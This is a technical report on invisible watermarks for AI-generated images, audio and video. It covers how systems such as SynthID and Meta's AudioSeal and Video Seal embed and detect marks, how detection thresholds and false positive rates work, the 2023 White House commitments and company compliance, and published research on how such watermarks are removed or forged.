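# Invisible watermarks for AI-generated images, audio and video: how they work and how well they hold

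## What an invisible watermark does, and what companies promised in 2023

An invisible watermark is a signal that software hides in the pixels of an image or video, or in the sound wave of a recording. People cannot see or hear it, but a matching detector can read it. Companies that run generative AI models add these marks to their output so that someone who later finds a file can learn whose tools produced it. The best-known system is SynthID, which Google DeepMind launched in August 2023. Meta has built its own systems, including AudioSeal for audio and Video Seal for video.

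Invisible watermarking is older than generative AI. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on hiding messages in media. Early methods used fixed mathematical transforms, while most recent ones train neural networks. Watermarking became a matter of public policy in July 2023, when seven US companies promised the White House they would develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and pictures.

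### Metadata, classifiers and watermarks

There are three main ways to tell that a file came from an AI model. One is C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin and edits that is attached to the file. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the verification company Truepic started the standard in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. The record can state which tool made the file and when, and the signature lets a reader check who issued it. But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing and changes of file format as other ways to lose it.

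A classifier is a program trained to guess, from appearance alone, whether a picture is AI-generated. It needs no help from whoever built the generator. Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable than provenance methods and expect the task to get harder as generators improve. They add that even a perfect classifier would not necessarily show which model made the picture.

Like metadata, watermarks need the generator's maker to cooperate, but the signal is in the picture and can survive a screenshot. A watermark holds much less information than a metadata record, however, so OpenAI now puts both in its images. Google has also explored fingerprinting, where a company stores a compact numerical description of each output in a database and searches it for near matches. False matches become more common as the database grows.

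A detected watermark is evidence of a picture's origin, not of whether the picture is true or false. OpenAI warns on a help page that a positive result does not confirm that a file is accurate, unedited or shown in the right context, and does not reveal who made it or why. An honest illustration and a fake news photograph carry the same kind of mark if the same model generated them. A genuine photograph can also carry one after a little AI retouching, and Google's detector does not distinguish files that AI made from files that AI only edited, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. A real photograph with a false caption has no mark, though it may deceive more people than a marked image.

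A missing watermark doesn't show whether a file is AI-generated. The file may come from a camera, from a model whose maker adds no watermark, or from a time before the maker started adding one. Cropping, noise or compression may also have damaged the signal, and an audio clip may be too short for the detector to find a mark. When SynthID launched, Gowal and Kohli (2023) told customers in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* that an image with no detected mark was unlikely to come from Imagen, Google's image generator. That claim covered only one model. Today's public detector accepts files from any source, and Google says only that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

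### The encoder, the decoder and the detection threshold

A watermarking system has two parts, usually a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes an image and returns a nearly identical one that contains the mark. The decoder takes any image and returns a score for how likely it is to contain the mark. Many systems also hide a payload, a string of bits that can record which model or customer made the file. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partner companies, carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

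Invisible watermarks involve a trade-off between invisibility, robustness and payload size. A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer payload holds more information but is harder to recover intact. Suppose that after some compression the decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors and no error correction. A 32-bit payload would then come back intact about 72% of the time, and a 136-bit payload only about 25% of the time. The trade-off is harder for images such as logos, pixel art and slow gradients, which have little texture to hide a signal in. Gowal and colleagues note that a company can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

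Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of marked files that it reports as marked. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked files that it reports as marked. Both are needed, because a detector that reported every file as marked would have a perfect true positive rate.

A common test shows how the two rates depend on each other. The company embeds a known 32-bit payload, the decoder reads 32 bits from the image being tested, and the detector counts how many match. The decoder produces 32 bits even for an unmarked photograph. If each of those bits is a fair coin flip, about 16 will match by luck, and the chance of exactly *k* matches is C(32, *k*) / 2³², where C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 32. Summing this from *k* = 23 to 32 gives 43,081,973 / 4,294,967,296, or 1.003%, so a detector that requires at least 23 matches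 will flag about one unmarked image in a hundred.

Requiring more matching bits reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more marked files. The last column below assumes someone has edited a marked image, leaving each bit with an 80% chance of being read correctly.

| Matches required | False positive rate | False alarms in a billion unmarked photos | Edited marked images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
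| 23 of 32 | 1.003% | about 10 million | 91% |
| 25 of 32 | 0.105% | about 1.05 million | 70% |
| 28 of 32 | 0.00097% | about 9,700 | 20% |

Gowal and colleagues calibrated each system in their comparison to a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked photos would raise a million false alarms. If it also held a million marked photos and caught every one, half of its alarms would still be wrong. Tracing files to customers increases the risk of false alarms, because a detector that compares an image with a thousand customers' payloads has a thousand chances of a false match. Even the 28-bit threshold would then wrongly flag almost 1% of unmarked images.

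Gowal and colleagues warn that the coin-flip model can give too low a false positive rate, because the bits a real decoder produces do not behave like fair coins. They instead measure false positives on large sets of unmarked images and use the results to set the threshold. SynthID also detects the mark separately from reading the payload, so detection does not depend on counting matches. A detector can also report an uncertain result, as the first release of SynthID did by labelling borderline images "possibly detected".

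### What an attacker has to work with

The damage described so far is accidental, but an attacker may also target the mark deliberately. Removal means altering a marked file so that the detector misses the mark but the file stays usable. Forgery means making the detector report a mark on a file that the company's tools never produced. The difficulty of either depends largely on what the attacker can access.

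An attacker with no access to the detector can distort the image or rebuild it with another generative model, but cannot check whether the watermark is gone. They can also train a substitute detector and hope that whatever works against it will work against the real one. An attacker who can query the detector has a much easier task, because they can try many versions of a file and keep one that gets the result they want. An attacker with full access to the detector's model, meaning its architecture and weights, can calculate which tiny pixel changes will alter its score without sending any queries. Having pairs of the same image with and without the watermark also helps an attacker.

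Gowal and colleagues say that watermarks are particularly easy to remove once a company has publicly released its watermarking models. Their goal for SynthID is to make attacks by outsiders without the model too expensive to run at scale. They do not expect to stop a determined attacker who has the weights.

Deployed systems differ in how much access they give the public to their watermark detectors. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two makers of open image models, have used a watermarking library whose encoder and decoder anyone can download, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). Google keeps SynthID's image decoder private but has let the public query it since November 2025, when it added image checks to its Gemini app. Making a detector more useful to the public also makes it more useful to someone testing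 an attack. Google sets daily limits on its public portal and bans bulk checking, which at least slows down anyone who needs thousands of tries.

### The promise of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the fifth, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to develop and deploy mechanisms that let users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, including "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". They also promised tools or programming interfaces for checking whether content came from their own systems. The watermark or provenance data was to identify the service or model, but did not have to identify the user.

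Because of the word "or", a company could keep this promise with signed metadata alone, without changing any pixels. A screenshot removes that metadata, though, so "robust" overstates how durable it is.

The promise was narrow in other ways. It did not cover text, content that people can readily tell from reality, or content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which for images was OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It also covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark, and set no deadline for developing one.

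Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains the same watermarking promise but covers more systems, because whether a new model is covered depends on how it compares with the signatory's own best model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

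Nobody was responsible for enforcing the commitments. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called them a first step toward binding obligations. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government had set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments.

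### What the signatories did

Google acted first among the three companies whose watermarks matter most in this report. On 29 August 2023, less than six weeks after the announcement, it released a test version of SynthID to a limited number of cloud customers who used Imagen. By October 2025 it was watermarking all of its AI-generated imagery.

OpenAI began with metadata, adding C2PA records to DALL-E 3 images in 2024. It also used an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model. It did not put an invisible watermark in its images until 19 May 2026, almost three years after the pledge, when it adopted Google's SynthID for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July. OpenAI was the first major rival of Google to build SynthID into its products.

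Rijsbosch and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta reported putting an invisible watermark in its images but had not shared the detector, so outsiders could not check for it. By October 2026 Meta ran its own public checker for images from its Muse Image models. Google's portal finds only SynthID marks, so a user who thinks an image could have come from either company has to use both tools.

Wang and colleagues made the main attempt to score compliance. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 signatories' public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. Watermarking and provenance had the highest average score of the eight, at 92%, while the average company met only 53% of the indicators overall. The 92% is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, and Apple scored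 zero.

Even the lower figure is weak evidence about invisible watermarks. OpenAI received a full score on evidence from 2024, well before it put SynthID in its images, because the researchers followed the wording of the pledge, which accepted metadata. They awarded points based on public documentation and did not test whether any of the marks worked.

Rijsbosch and colleagues generated at least two images with each of 50 widely used image generators and inspected the files, the documentation and any available code. Only 19 of the 50 (38%) used some form of machine-readable marking, so most people looking for a free image generator in early 2025 would have found one that didn't mark its images. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Gemini using both. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator had only C2PA metadata. The study measured adoption across the market,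 not compliance with the 2023 pledge, which most of the 50 providers never signed. It may have missed some watermarks, since an outsider cannot find an undisclosed watermark without its detector.

Since then the volume of watermarked content has grown rapidly, at least at Google. In October 2025 Gowal and colleagues put SynthID's total at more than 10 billion images and video frames. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, gave more than 20 billion pieces of content that November. The total passed 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, along with 60,000 years of audio, and in October 2026 Constantin reported more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. These are Google's own counts, and they can't be used to calculate a reliable growth rate because the earliest counts video frames and the latest counts videos.

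Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Journalists and researchers had been testing an early version since May 2025. The site accepts images, video and audio, and shows which segments of a video or audio file carry a mark. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, a restriction criticised by Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. This goes further than the 2023 pledge, which required each company only to provide a way of checking for its own content, but the detector doesn't cover most of the companies that signed.

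## How the watermark is put in and read

Google's fullest account of SynthID covers SynthID-Image, the version for pictures. In it, Gowal and colleagues explain how Google trains the system and why they chose its design. Outsiders still know little about the networks themselves. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that details of both Google's and Meta's deployed systems are scarce.

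### Training the encoder and decoder together

Google trains the encoder and decoder as a pair. In each step the encoder marks an image, the training program applies a random edit such as a crop or JPEG compression, and the decoder scores the result. The decoder also scores edited images that have no mark, so that it doesn't mistake the traces of editing for a watermark. The program then adjusts both networks to make errors rarer. As a formula, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that

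minimise the average of ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

In this formula, *x* is an image, τ is a random edit, and ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, with +1 meaning "marked" and −1 meaning "unmarked". The first term penalizes missed marks and the second penalizes false alarms. *d* measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and the condition at the end keeps that difference to at most ε so that the encoder can't, for example, stamp a large logo on every picture. The random edits are needed because the two networks could otherwise learn a fragile pattern that the first JPEG compression would erase.

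*d* is the hardest part to define, because no formula captures what people notice. Souček and colleagues point out that a common measure, the average squared change in pixel values, treats a change in clear sky the same as a change in dense foliage, though people see the first much more easily. Gowal and colleagues use such measures with caution, mostly to compare one model with another. To judge invisibility, members of their team looked at original and marked images side by side and tried to pick the marked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, which is close to guessing.

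The formula also averages over ordinary edits, but an attacker needs only one edit that defeats the watermark. Gowal and colleagues say that training against the worst case remains largely unsolved.

### Why Google marks finished images

SynthID-Image is a post-hoc watermark, meaning the encoder works on a finished image and needs no information about the model that made it. Google runs many generators and replaces them often. If each had its own built-in watermark, Google would need a separate detector for every model and version, or one detector trained to recognise them all. A post-hoc watermark needs only one detector, and its payload can record which model made the image. Engineers can also update the watermark or switch it off without changing the generator.

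Detection speed also matters, and some built-in watermarks are slow to read. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, because social networks and search engines may eventually check most of what people share.

A post-hoc mark always alters the picture. Adding it also makes the user wait longer, though Google tries to keep the extra time to a single-digit percentage of the generation time. Google can't recall a mark after the image has left its servers. It can improve the decoder at any time, but the decoder must still read marks made by older encoders, with any weaknesses those marks have.

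Google also makes the mark depend on the content of the image. If the encoder added the same faint pattern to every picture, someone could extract the pattern and paste it onto a real photograph. Google therefore adds terms to the training objective that make a mark from one image less likely to be detected on another. Gowal and colleagues don't report how often a transplanted mark still works. They recommend that the same prompt and random seed always produce the same marked image, because someone could compare two copies with different marks and expose the pattern.

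### Detection, payload and the option to abstain

SynthID's decoder produces a separate score for whether a mark is present, so it can detect a mark without being given the expected payload. A detector that counts matching bits must be given that payload, which is awkward when different models and customers use different ones. The separate score is also more accurate. When Gowal and colleagues detected SynthID-O, the variant for partner companies, by its payload alone, the detection rate under the harshest combinations of edits fell from 98% to 92%.

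A raw score doesn't show how surprising it would be for an unmarked image. Google's answer is to compare it with the scores of *n* unmarked images held back for calibration:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 9,999 unmarked images and four of them score at least as high as the image being checked. Then *p* is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that reports a mark only when *p* is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked images, whatever the distribution of scores.

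A second *p*-value, calculated from a set of marked images, is small when the image scores lower than almost all of them. The detector can report a mark if only the first value is small, and no mark if only the second is. A badly damaged image may fit both groups or neither, and then the detector can abstain. This lets a company limit both false alarms and missed marks, but stricter limits leave more images without an answer.

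The guarantee holds only if the calibration images resemble the ones people submit. If they no longer do, the company can replace the calibration set without retraining the decoder. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false positive rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 unmarked images.

Souček and colleagues prefer the bit-counting formula because it gives a false positive rate without calibration. But the formula depends on the coin-flip assumption. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) found that their decoder's bits were correlated and heavily biased, so they had to add a correction before using the formula. Calibration is the safer basis for a public detector, though the formula may be the only option for false positive rates as low as one in a billion.

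### Google's test of SynthID-O

In October 2025 Gowal and colleagues published a comparison of SynthID-O with seven other watermarking models. They marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, at 512 by 512 pixels, and applied 30 ordinary edits, including rotation, colour changes, noise, overlaid text and compression. They ran the test once with the edits at random strengths and once with every edit at its harshest setting. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the harshest edits.

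The table shows the share of marked images that three of the models detected. Watermark Anything, a Meta model with a 32-bit payload, came second overall. Video Seal 1.0, also from Meta, carries 256 bits, while SynthID-O carries 136.

| Edits | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | Video Seal 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 89% |
| All 30, harshest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 77% |
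| Spatial edits such as rotation, harshest | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 52% |
| Combined edits, harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 31% |

SynthID-O's lead is largest when several edits are combined, as often happens when people crop, filter and repost a picture. Its payload is less robust than its detection score. Under the harshest combinations, the decoder read 89.5% of the bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong on average. To recover a customer's number from such an image, a company would need error correction, which the test did not use.

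Google ran this test on its own product, using a list of edits its engineers had compiled while developing SynthID. The makers of the other models had trained them against different lists, so the choice of edits may explain some of the gap. The test also used only photographs, with no logos, pixel art or other flat images. Above all, the table covers only ordinary edits, not deliberate attacks, so a 99.72% detection rate doesn't mean an attacker would fail 99.72% of the time.

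The human quality study included flat images. Gowal and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Google's Imagen 2 model in 25 categories, including logos, line drawings and historic photographs. Outside raters saw either the original or the marked version and looked for visible flaws. The researchers collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking model, half of them for unmarked pictures, and compared how often raters reported flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. They also added ten pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who spotted fewer than 70% of those ten.

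SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, followed by Video Seal 1.0. StegaStamp, an older model that withstood noise as well as or better than SynthID-O, added the most. The first version of Video Seal did well on computed quality scores but badly with people, which illustrates why the researchers distrust those scores. Showing people one version at a time is realistic, since most viewers never see the original, but it is an easier test for the watermark to pass than a side-by-side comparison.

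### Marks made during generation

An in-generation watermark is added while the content is being generated, so it needs no separate encoder at the end. Most of these designs are for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed representation of the image, then use an image decoder to turn the result into pixels. This image decoder is part of the generator and is separate from the watermark decoder.

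Stable Signature puts the mark in the weights of the generator's image decoder. Fernandez and colleagues first train an ordinary watermark encoder and decoder, then discard the encoder. They choose a 48-bit signature and fine-tune the image decoder until the watermark decoder can read that signature in every picture the generator produces. This takes about a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training images.

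At a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion, the watermark was detected in 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their size, and 65% of images that had undergone a crop, a colour change and JPEG compression together. These results aren't comparable with SynthID-O's, because Google's test used a false positive rate a million times as high.

The main advantage of Stable Signature is that the mark is in the model's weights, so users have no separate marking step to skip. Anyone running the original Stable Diffusion code could turn off its post-hoc watermark by disabling a single line. A person who has the Stable Signature weights can still modify them.

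The main drawback is that each signature needs its own image decoder. *METR* (2024), a paper on watermarks with many distinct messages, calls this infeasible for a service that wants to identify millions of users. Making a million decoders at a minute each would take about 700 days on one processor. A large company could manage that, but storing and running a million versions would be harder. Identification also becomes less reliable after editing. With 100,000 possible users, Fernandez and colleagues identified the right user for 98% of unedited images and 40% of images with the combined edit.

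In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) put the mark in the starting noise. They take the Fourier transform of the noise, which describes it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and replace the low frequencies with a secret pattern of concentric rings. They then transform the noise back and let the model generate a picture as usual. To check an image, they run the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, without needing the prompt, and measure how close its low frequencies are to the secret pattern. An unmarked photograph should give something close to ordinary random noise, so they can calculate how likely a match that close would be by chance.

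This is a semantic watermark, which means it slightly changes the layout of the scene rather than adding a pattern on top of the pixels. It needs no training and works with existing diffusion models. The rings should survive rotation because rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, and a rotated ring looks the same.

Reading the mark takes a lot of computation, however, because the detector needs the generative model and must run it backwards for every image. A detector can also tell apart only a small number of Tree-Ring keys, according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), so the method is poorly suited to identifying customers. The mark may also be less resistant to rotation than first reported. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) describes a reproduction with 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked images, scored by how often a marked image ranks above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing. After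 rotation, the reproduction scored 0.463, compared with 0.935 in the original work. The problem remained when the researchers changed the model version and the sampling method. The reproduction came close to the original results on unedited and blurred images, so a general coding error seems unlikely, but this is only one reproduction.

### Audio

An audio detector often has to find a short fake passage inside a long genuine recording, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's AudioSeal, which was designed for this problem. Its encoder produces a faint sound wave of the same length as the recording, and the program adds the two together. Its decoder then estimates the probability that each sample of the recording, at 16,000 samples per second,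 is watermarked.

The researchers train the two networks together, as with images, but they also remove the mark from random stretches of each clip by replacing them with the original sound, silence or another recording. The decoder has to label every sample correctly as marked or unmarked, so it learns where the mark starts and stops. To keep the mark inaudible, another part of the training objective compares its loudness with that of the speech at the same moment and in the same frequency range, because a louder sound hides a quieter one close to it in pitch.

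San Roman and colleagues tested how well watermarked passages can be located by marking part of a ten-second clip and measuring the overlap between the true and detected passages, where 1 is a perfect match. With one second marked, AudioSeal scored 0.99 and WavMark, the best earlier system, scored 0.35. AudioSeal was also up to 485 times faster at detection. WavMark tries to decode a one-second window, moves the window forward by a twentieth of a second and tries again, while AudioSeal processes the recording once. The difference in speed is largest for unmarked audio, which is most of what a platform receives.

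AudioSeal's average accuracy across a range of edits was 96%, against 85% for WavMark. But a filter that removed low frequencies cut AudioSeal's accuracy to 61%, while WavMark's was 100%. The averages somewhat overstate how well both systems would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit separately. A deployed detector has to use one threshold for all edits, because its operator doesn't know which edit someone has made.

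An optional 16-bit payload records which model made a clip. Reading the payload is much less reliable than detecting the watermark. With 10,000 possible model versions, AudioSeal identified the right one for 56.4% of clips across the edits tested.

Google also uses SynthID to mark audio, with a different method. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that it would mark all published audio from its music model Lyria. SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and uses it to add an inaudible mark to the recording. According to Mezha.Media, Google says the mark survives changes in speed. Songs from the later Lyria 3 model are also marked, and users can check audio files in the Gemini app, according to The Batch's *Gemini’s Music Generator*.

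### Video

A video is a series of images, so the simplest approach is to mark each frame. That is slow, and video compression can ruin the watermark. Compression formats store some frames in full and reconstruct others from them, which removes much of the faint detail that carries the watermark.

*Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) shrinks every fourth frame to 256 by 256 pixels, calculates a 96-bit mark for it, enlarges the mark to full size and adds it to that frame and the next three. To read the mark, the decoder estimates every bit in every frame and averages the estimates over the whole clip, so an error in one frame matters little if most of the others are right, and longer clips are easier to read.

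The researchers also included H.264, a widely used video compression format, in the training. Training depends on calculating how a small change in the mark would affect the decoder's answer, and H.264 software offers no way to do that. So they actually compressed the video, but calculated how to adjust the encoder as if compression had changed nothing. Training worked best when they started with still images and added compressed video later.

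On real videos, the decoder read 99% of the bits correctly without edits, 85% after compression and 73% after compression combined with other edits. Fernandez and colleagues say most clips would still be detectable, at a false positive rate of one in a million, after strong compression combined with a crop to half the area and a brightness change. That is optimistic, because their average result for this combination is barely above the detection threshold, so many clips probably fall below it. The team also admits that the mark can be annoying to look at, especially in flat areas such as sky, and that copying it across frames can leave shadows when objects move quickly.

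Meta's later model, Pixel Seal, aims to make the mark less visible. Souček and colleagues replace the formulas for visual similarity with a third network that learns to tell marked images from originals, and they train the encoder to fool it. They start training with a strong, visible mark and fade it gradually, because the networks learned nothing when the mark was faint from the start. For video, the encoder shares its broad description of the scene across four frames but calculates fine detail for each one, so it doesn't simply copy the mark onto moving objects.

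Pixel Seal carries 256 bits. On AI-generated images that had been cropped, compressed and changed in brightness, it read 91% of the bits correctly, against 69% for Video Seal 1.0. The gain is smaller for video, where Pixel Seal handled cropping and rotation better than Video Seal 1.0 but did slightly worse on compression alone, with 86% of bits correct against 87% to 89%.

Google says less about SynthID for video. Gowal and colleagues include video frames in their count of marked content and say that a video can be marked while it is still being generated, but their benchmark covers only still images. No one has directly compared SynthID-O with Pixel Seal, because Meta tested only publicly available models and Google published its results two months before Pixel Seal appeared.

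## How watermarks are removed and forged

### Adding noise and rebuilding the image

Google tested SynthID-O against ordinary edits, but an attacker can choose a method that targets the mark. The best-studied method is regeneration, which adds random noise to a marked image and then uses a denoiser or a generative model to rebuild a clean picture. An invisible mark has to be faint, so a modest amount of noise obscures it. The scene is much stronger than the noise, and the model has learned what pictures normally look like, so it can restore the scene without restoring the mark.

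Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, revised in 2024, proved a limit on how well any detector can work after this attack. Their proof treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The marked copy is another point, at most a distance Δ away. Noise of strength σ turns each point into a cloud of possible positions, and when σ is large compared with Δ, the two clouds almost coincide. Nobody can then tell reliably which cloud a noisy image came from. Rebuilding the picture doesn't help the detector, because the denoiser sees only the noisy version and can't recover information that the noise destroyed. The result is

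share of marked images missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − *L*Δ/σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Some versions of the attack add the noise to a compressed representation of the image, and *L* measures how much of the mark's size that representation preserves. If the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels, *L* is 1.

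At a false positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With *L* = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ, *L*Δ/σ is 0.86 and Φ(2.33 − 0.86) is about 0.93, so even the best possible detector would miss about 93% of marked images. Flagging 1% of files at random would miss 99% of them, so the noise leaves very little of the signal. If the noise is only a quarter as large as the mark, *L*Δ/σ is 4 and the guaranteed share of misses drops to about 5%.

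| Noise compared with mark size (*L* = 1) | Minimum missed at 1% false positives | Minimum missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.16Δ | 93% | 99% |
| σ = 0.5Δ | 63% | 86% |
| σ = 0.25Δ | 5% | 18% |

The bound applies even to detectors that have the secret key and to detectors not yet invented. Zhao and colleagues also proved that if a denoiser can restore a noisy unmarked image well, it can restore the marked copy equally well, with a somewhat higher chance of failure.

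The researchers tested the attack on four watermarks, using 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images. It removed more than 99% of the marks made by three of them, including two that Stable Diffusion has used. Removing the fourth, StegaStamp, required a diffusion model and a lot of noise, which also lowered the quality of the picture. StegaStamp typically changes a pixel by about 4% of the brightness range, compared with about 1% for the other three, and it visibly blurs the image. This fits the formula, in which a larger change to the image (Δ) requires more noise (σ) to remove.

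### What "provably" covers

The proof covers marks that move an image only a short distance. An attacker who has only the marked copy can't measure Δ or *L*, so they have to guess how much noise is enough, and the attack may fail. Nobody has a useful general upper limit on *L* for neural representations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could shape a mark so that the representation magnifies it, which would weaken attacks that add noise to the representation but not those that add noise to the pixels. One attack that worked well in their tests used a small compression network called a variational autoencoder (VAE). The proof doesn't cover this attack because the amount of noise it adds depends on the image.

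The proof also compares two rebuilt images, one from a marked original and one from an unmarked original. It does not show whether a detector could tell a rebuilt image from an untouched one.

The proof is not useful for semantic watermarks because they change the picture's layout, which makes Δ very large. When Zhao and colleagues attacked Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark hidden in the generator's starting noise, the detector still found at least 99.4% of the marks. The team recommended that researchers and companies move toward semantic watermarks.

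### Training a substitute detector

That recommendation soon ran into trouble. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a matching limit for regeneration at about the same time. They compared the whole population of marked images with the whole population of unmarked ones, so their result doesn't need an unmarked original for each marked image. After regeneration,

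share of marked images missed + share of unmarked images flagged ≥ 1 − erf(*d* / 2√2)

where *d* is the distance between the two populations relative to the noise, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 as *d* grows. If *d* is 0.86, as in the first example above, the two error rates must add up to at least 67%, wherever the company sets its threshold.

Saberi and colleagues found that regeneration worked against watermarks that make small changes but failed against Tree-Ring. So they trained an ordinary image classifier to tell Tree-Ring images from unmarked ones, then calculated small pixel changes that fooled the classifier. The same changes fooled the real Tree-Ring detector, though the researchers hadn't used it to design them. The detector's score fell to 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, meaning that it usually ranked marked images below unmarked ones.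 The attack changed each pixel value by at most 1% of its range. Attacking StegaStamp required changes of about 5%, which people may notice.

Tree-Ring is robust to random noise but fragile against changes an attacker chooses deliberately. The attacker needs a collection of images known to carry the mark and a similar collection without it. Marked images are hard to get from a small private service, but much easier to get from a popular generator whose images are widely available online. Saberi and colleagues still thought a robust watermark might be possible, but said it would need to make large enough changes to the image, resist simple classifiers and resist noise copied from other marked images.

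### The argument in *Watermarks in the Sand*

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, made a broader argument that doesn't depend on the mark being small. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two things:

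- a judge that can score how well an output answers the original prompt
- a way of making small random changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can reach most of the good answers in a reasonable time

An attacker can remove a watermark by repeatedly changing a small part of the image, keeping each change only if a judge of image quality scores the result at least as high as the original. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of all high-quality images, so enough of these random changes will almost certainly produce one it doesn't flag. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even need to know which watermark was used.

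The first assumption is fairly safe, because judging an image is usually easier than making one, and the model that made the image can often rate it. The second is harder to check. A series of small changes may not lead from one good picture to most of the others, especially when the prompt asks for a particular person in a particular place. Zhang and colleagues point out that a prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for a watermark either, but many real prompts are neither that narrow nor completely open-ended.

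The theorem also guarantees an equally good answer to the prompt, but that may not be the same picture. This is enough for someone who needs any illustration of a sunset, but not for someone who wants to circulate one specific fake photograph. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) ran the attack on 150 marked images. It removed every mark, but only 64 of the results stayed within their limit for similarity to the original. Each image took dozens of rebuilding steps, so the attack was too slow to run on their full collection.

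Zhang and colleagues expect better AI models to help attackers more than defenders, because better models are better at judging the quality of an output. They also imagine a model that can follow very complicated instructions. An attacker could add arbitrary conditions until only one good answer remained, leaving the model no freedom to hide a mark. But they accept that weaker watermarks can still trace exact copies and make misinformation more expensive to produce.

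### Attacks on SynthID

Google's goal of making attacks too expensive to run at scale is closer to this weaker standard. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID against weak regeneration attacks, such as those that use VAEs, to make sure it survived.

In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine removal methods on SynthID, including two of their own. Their results closely match Google's account. The VAE attack failed on every image, while the other eight methods, including ordinary regeneration with a diffusion model, removed the watermark from every image. Google seems to have defended SynthID against the VAE attack it named, but not against stronger attacks.

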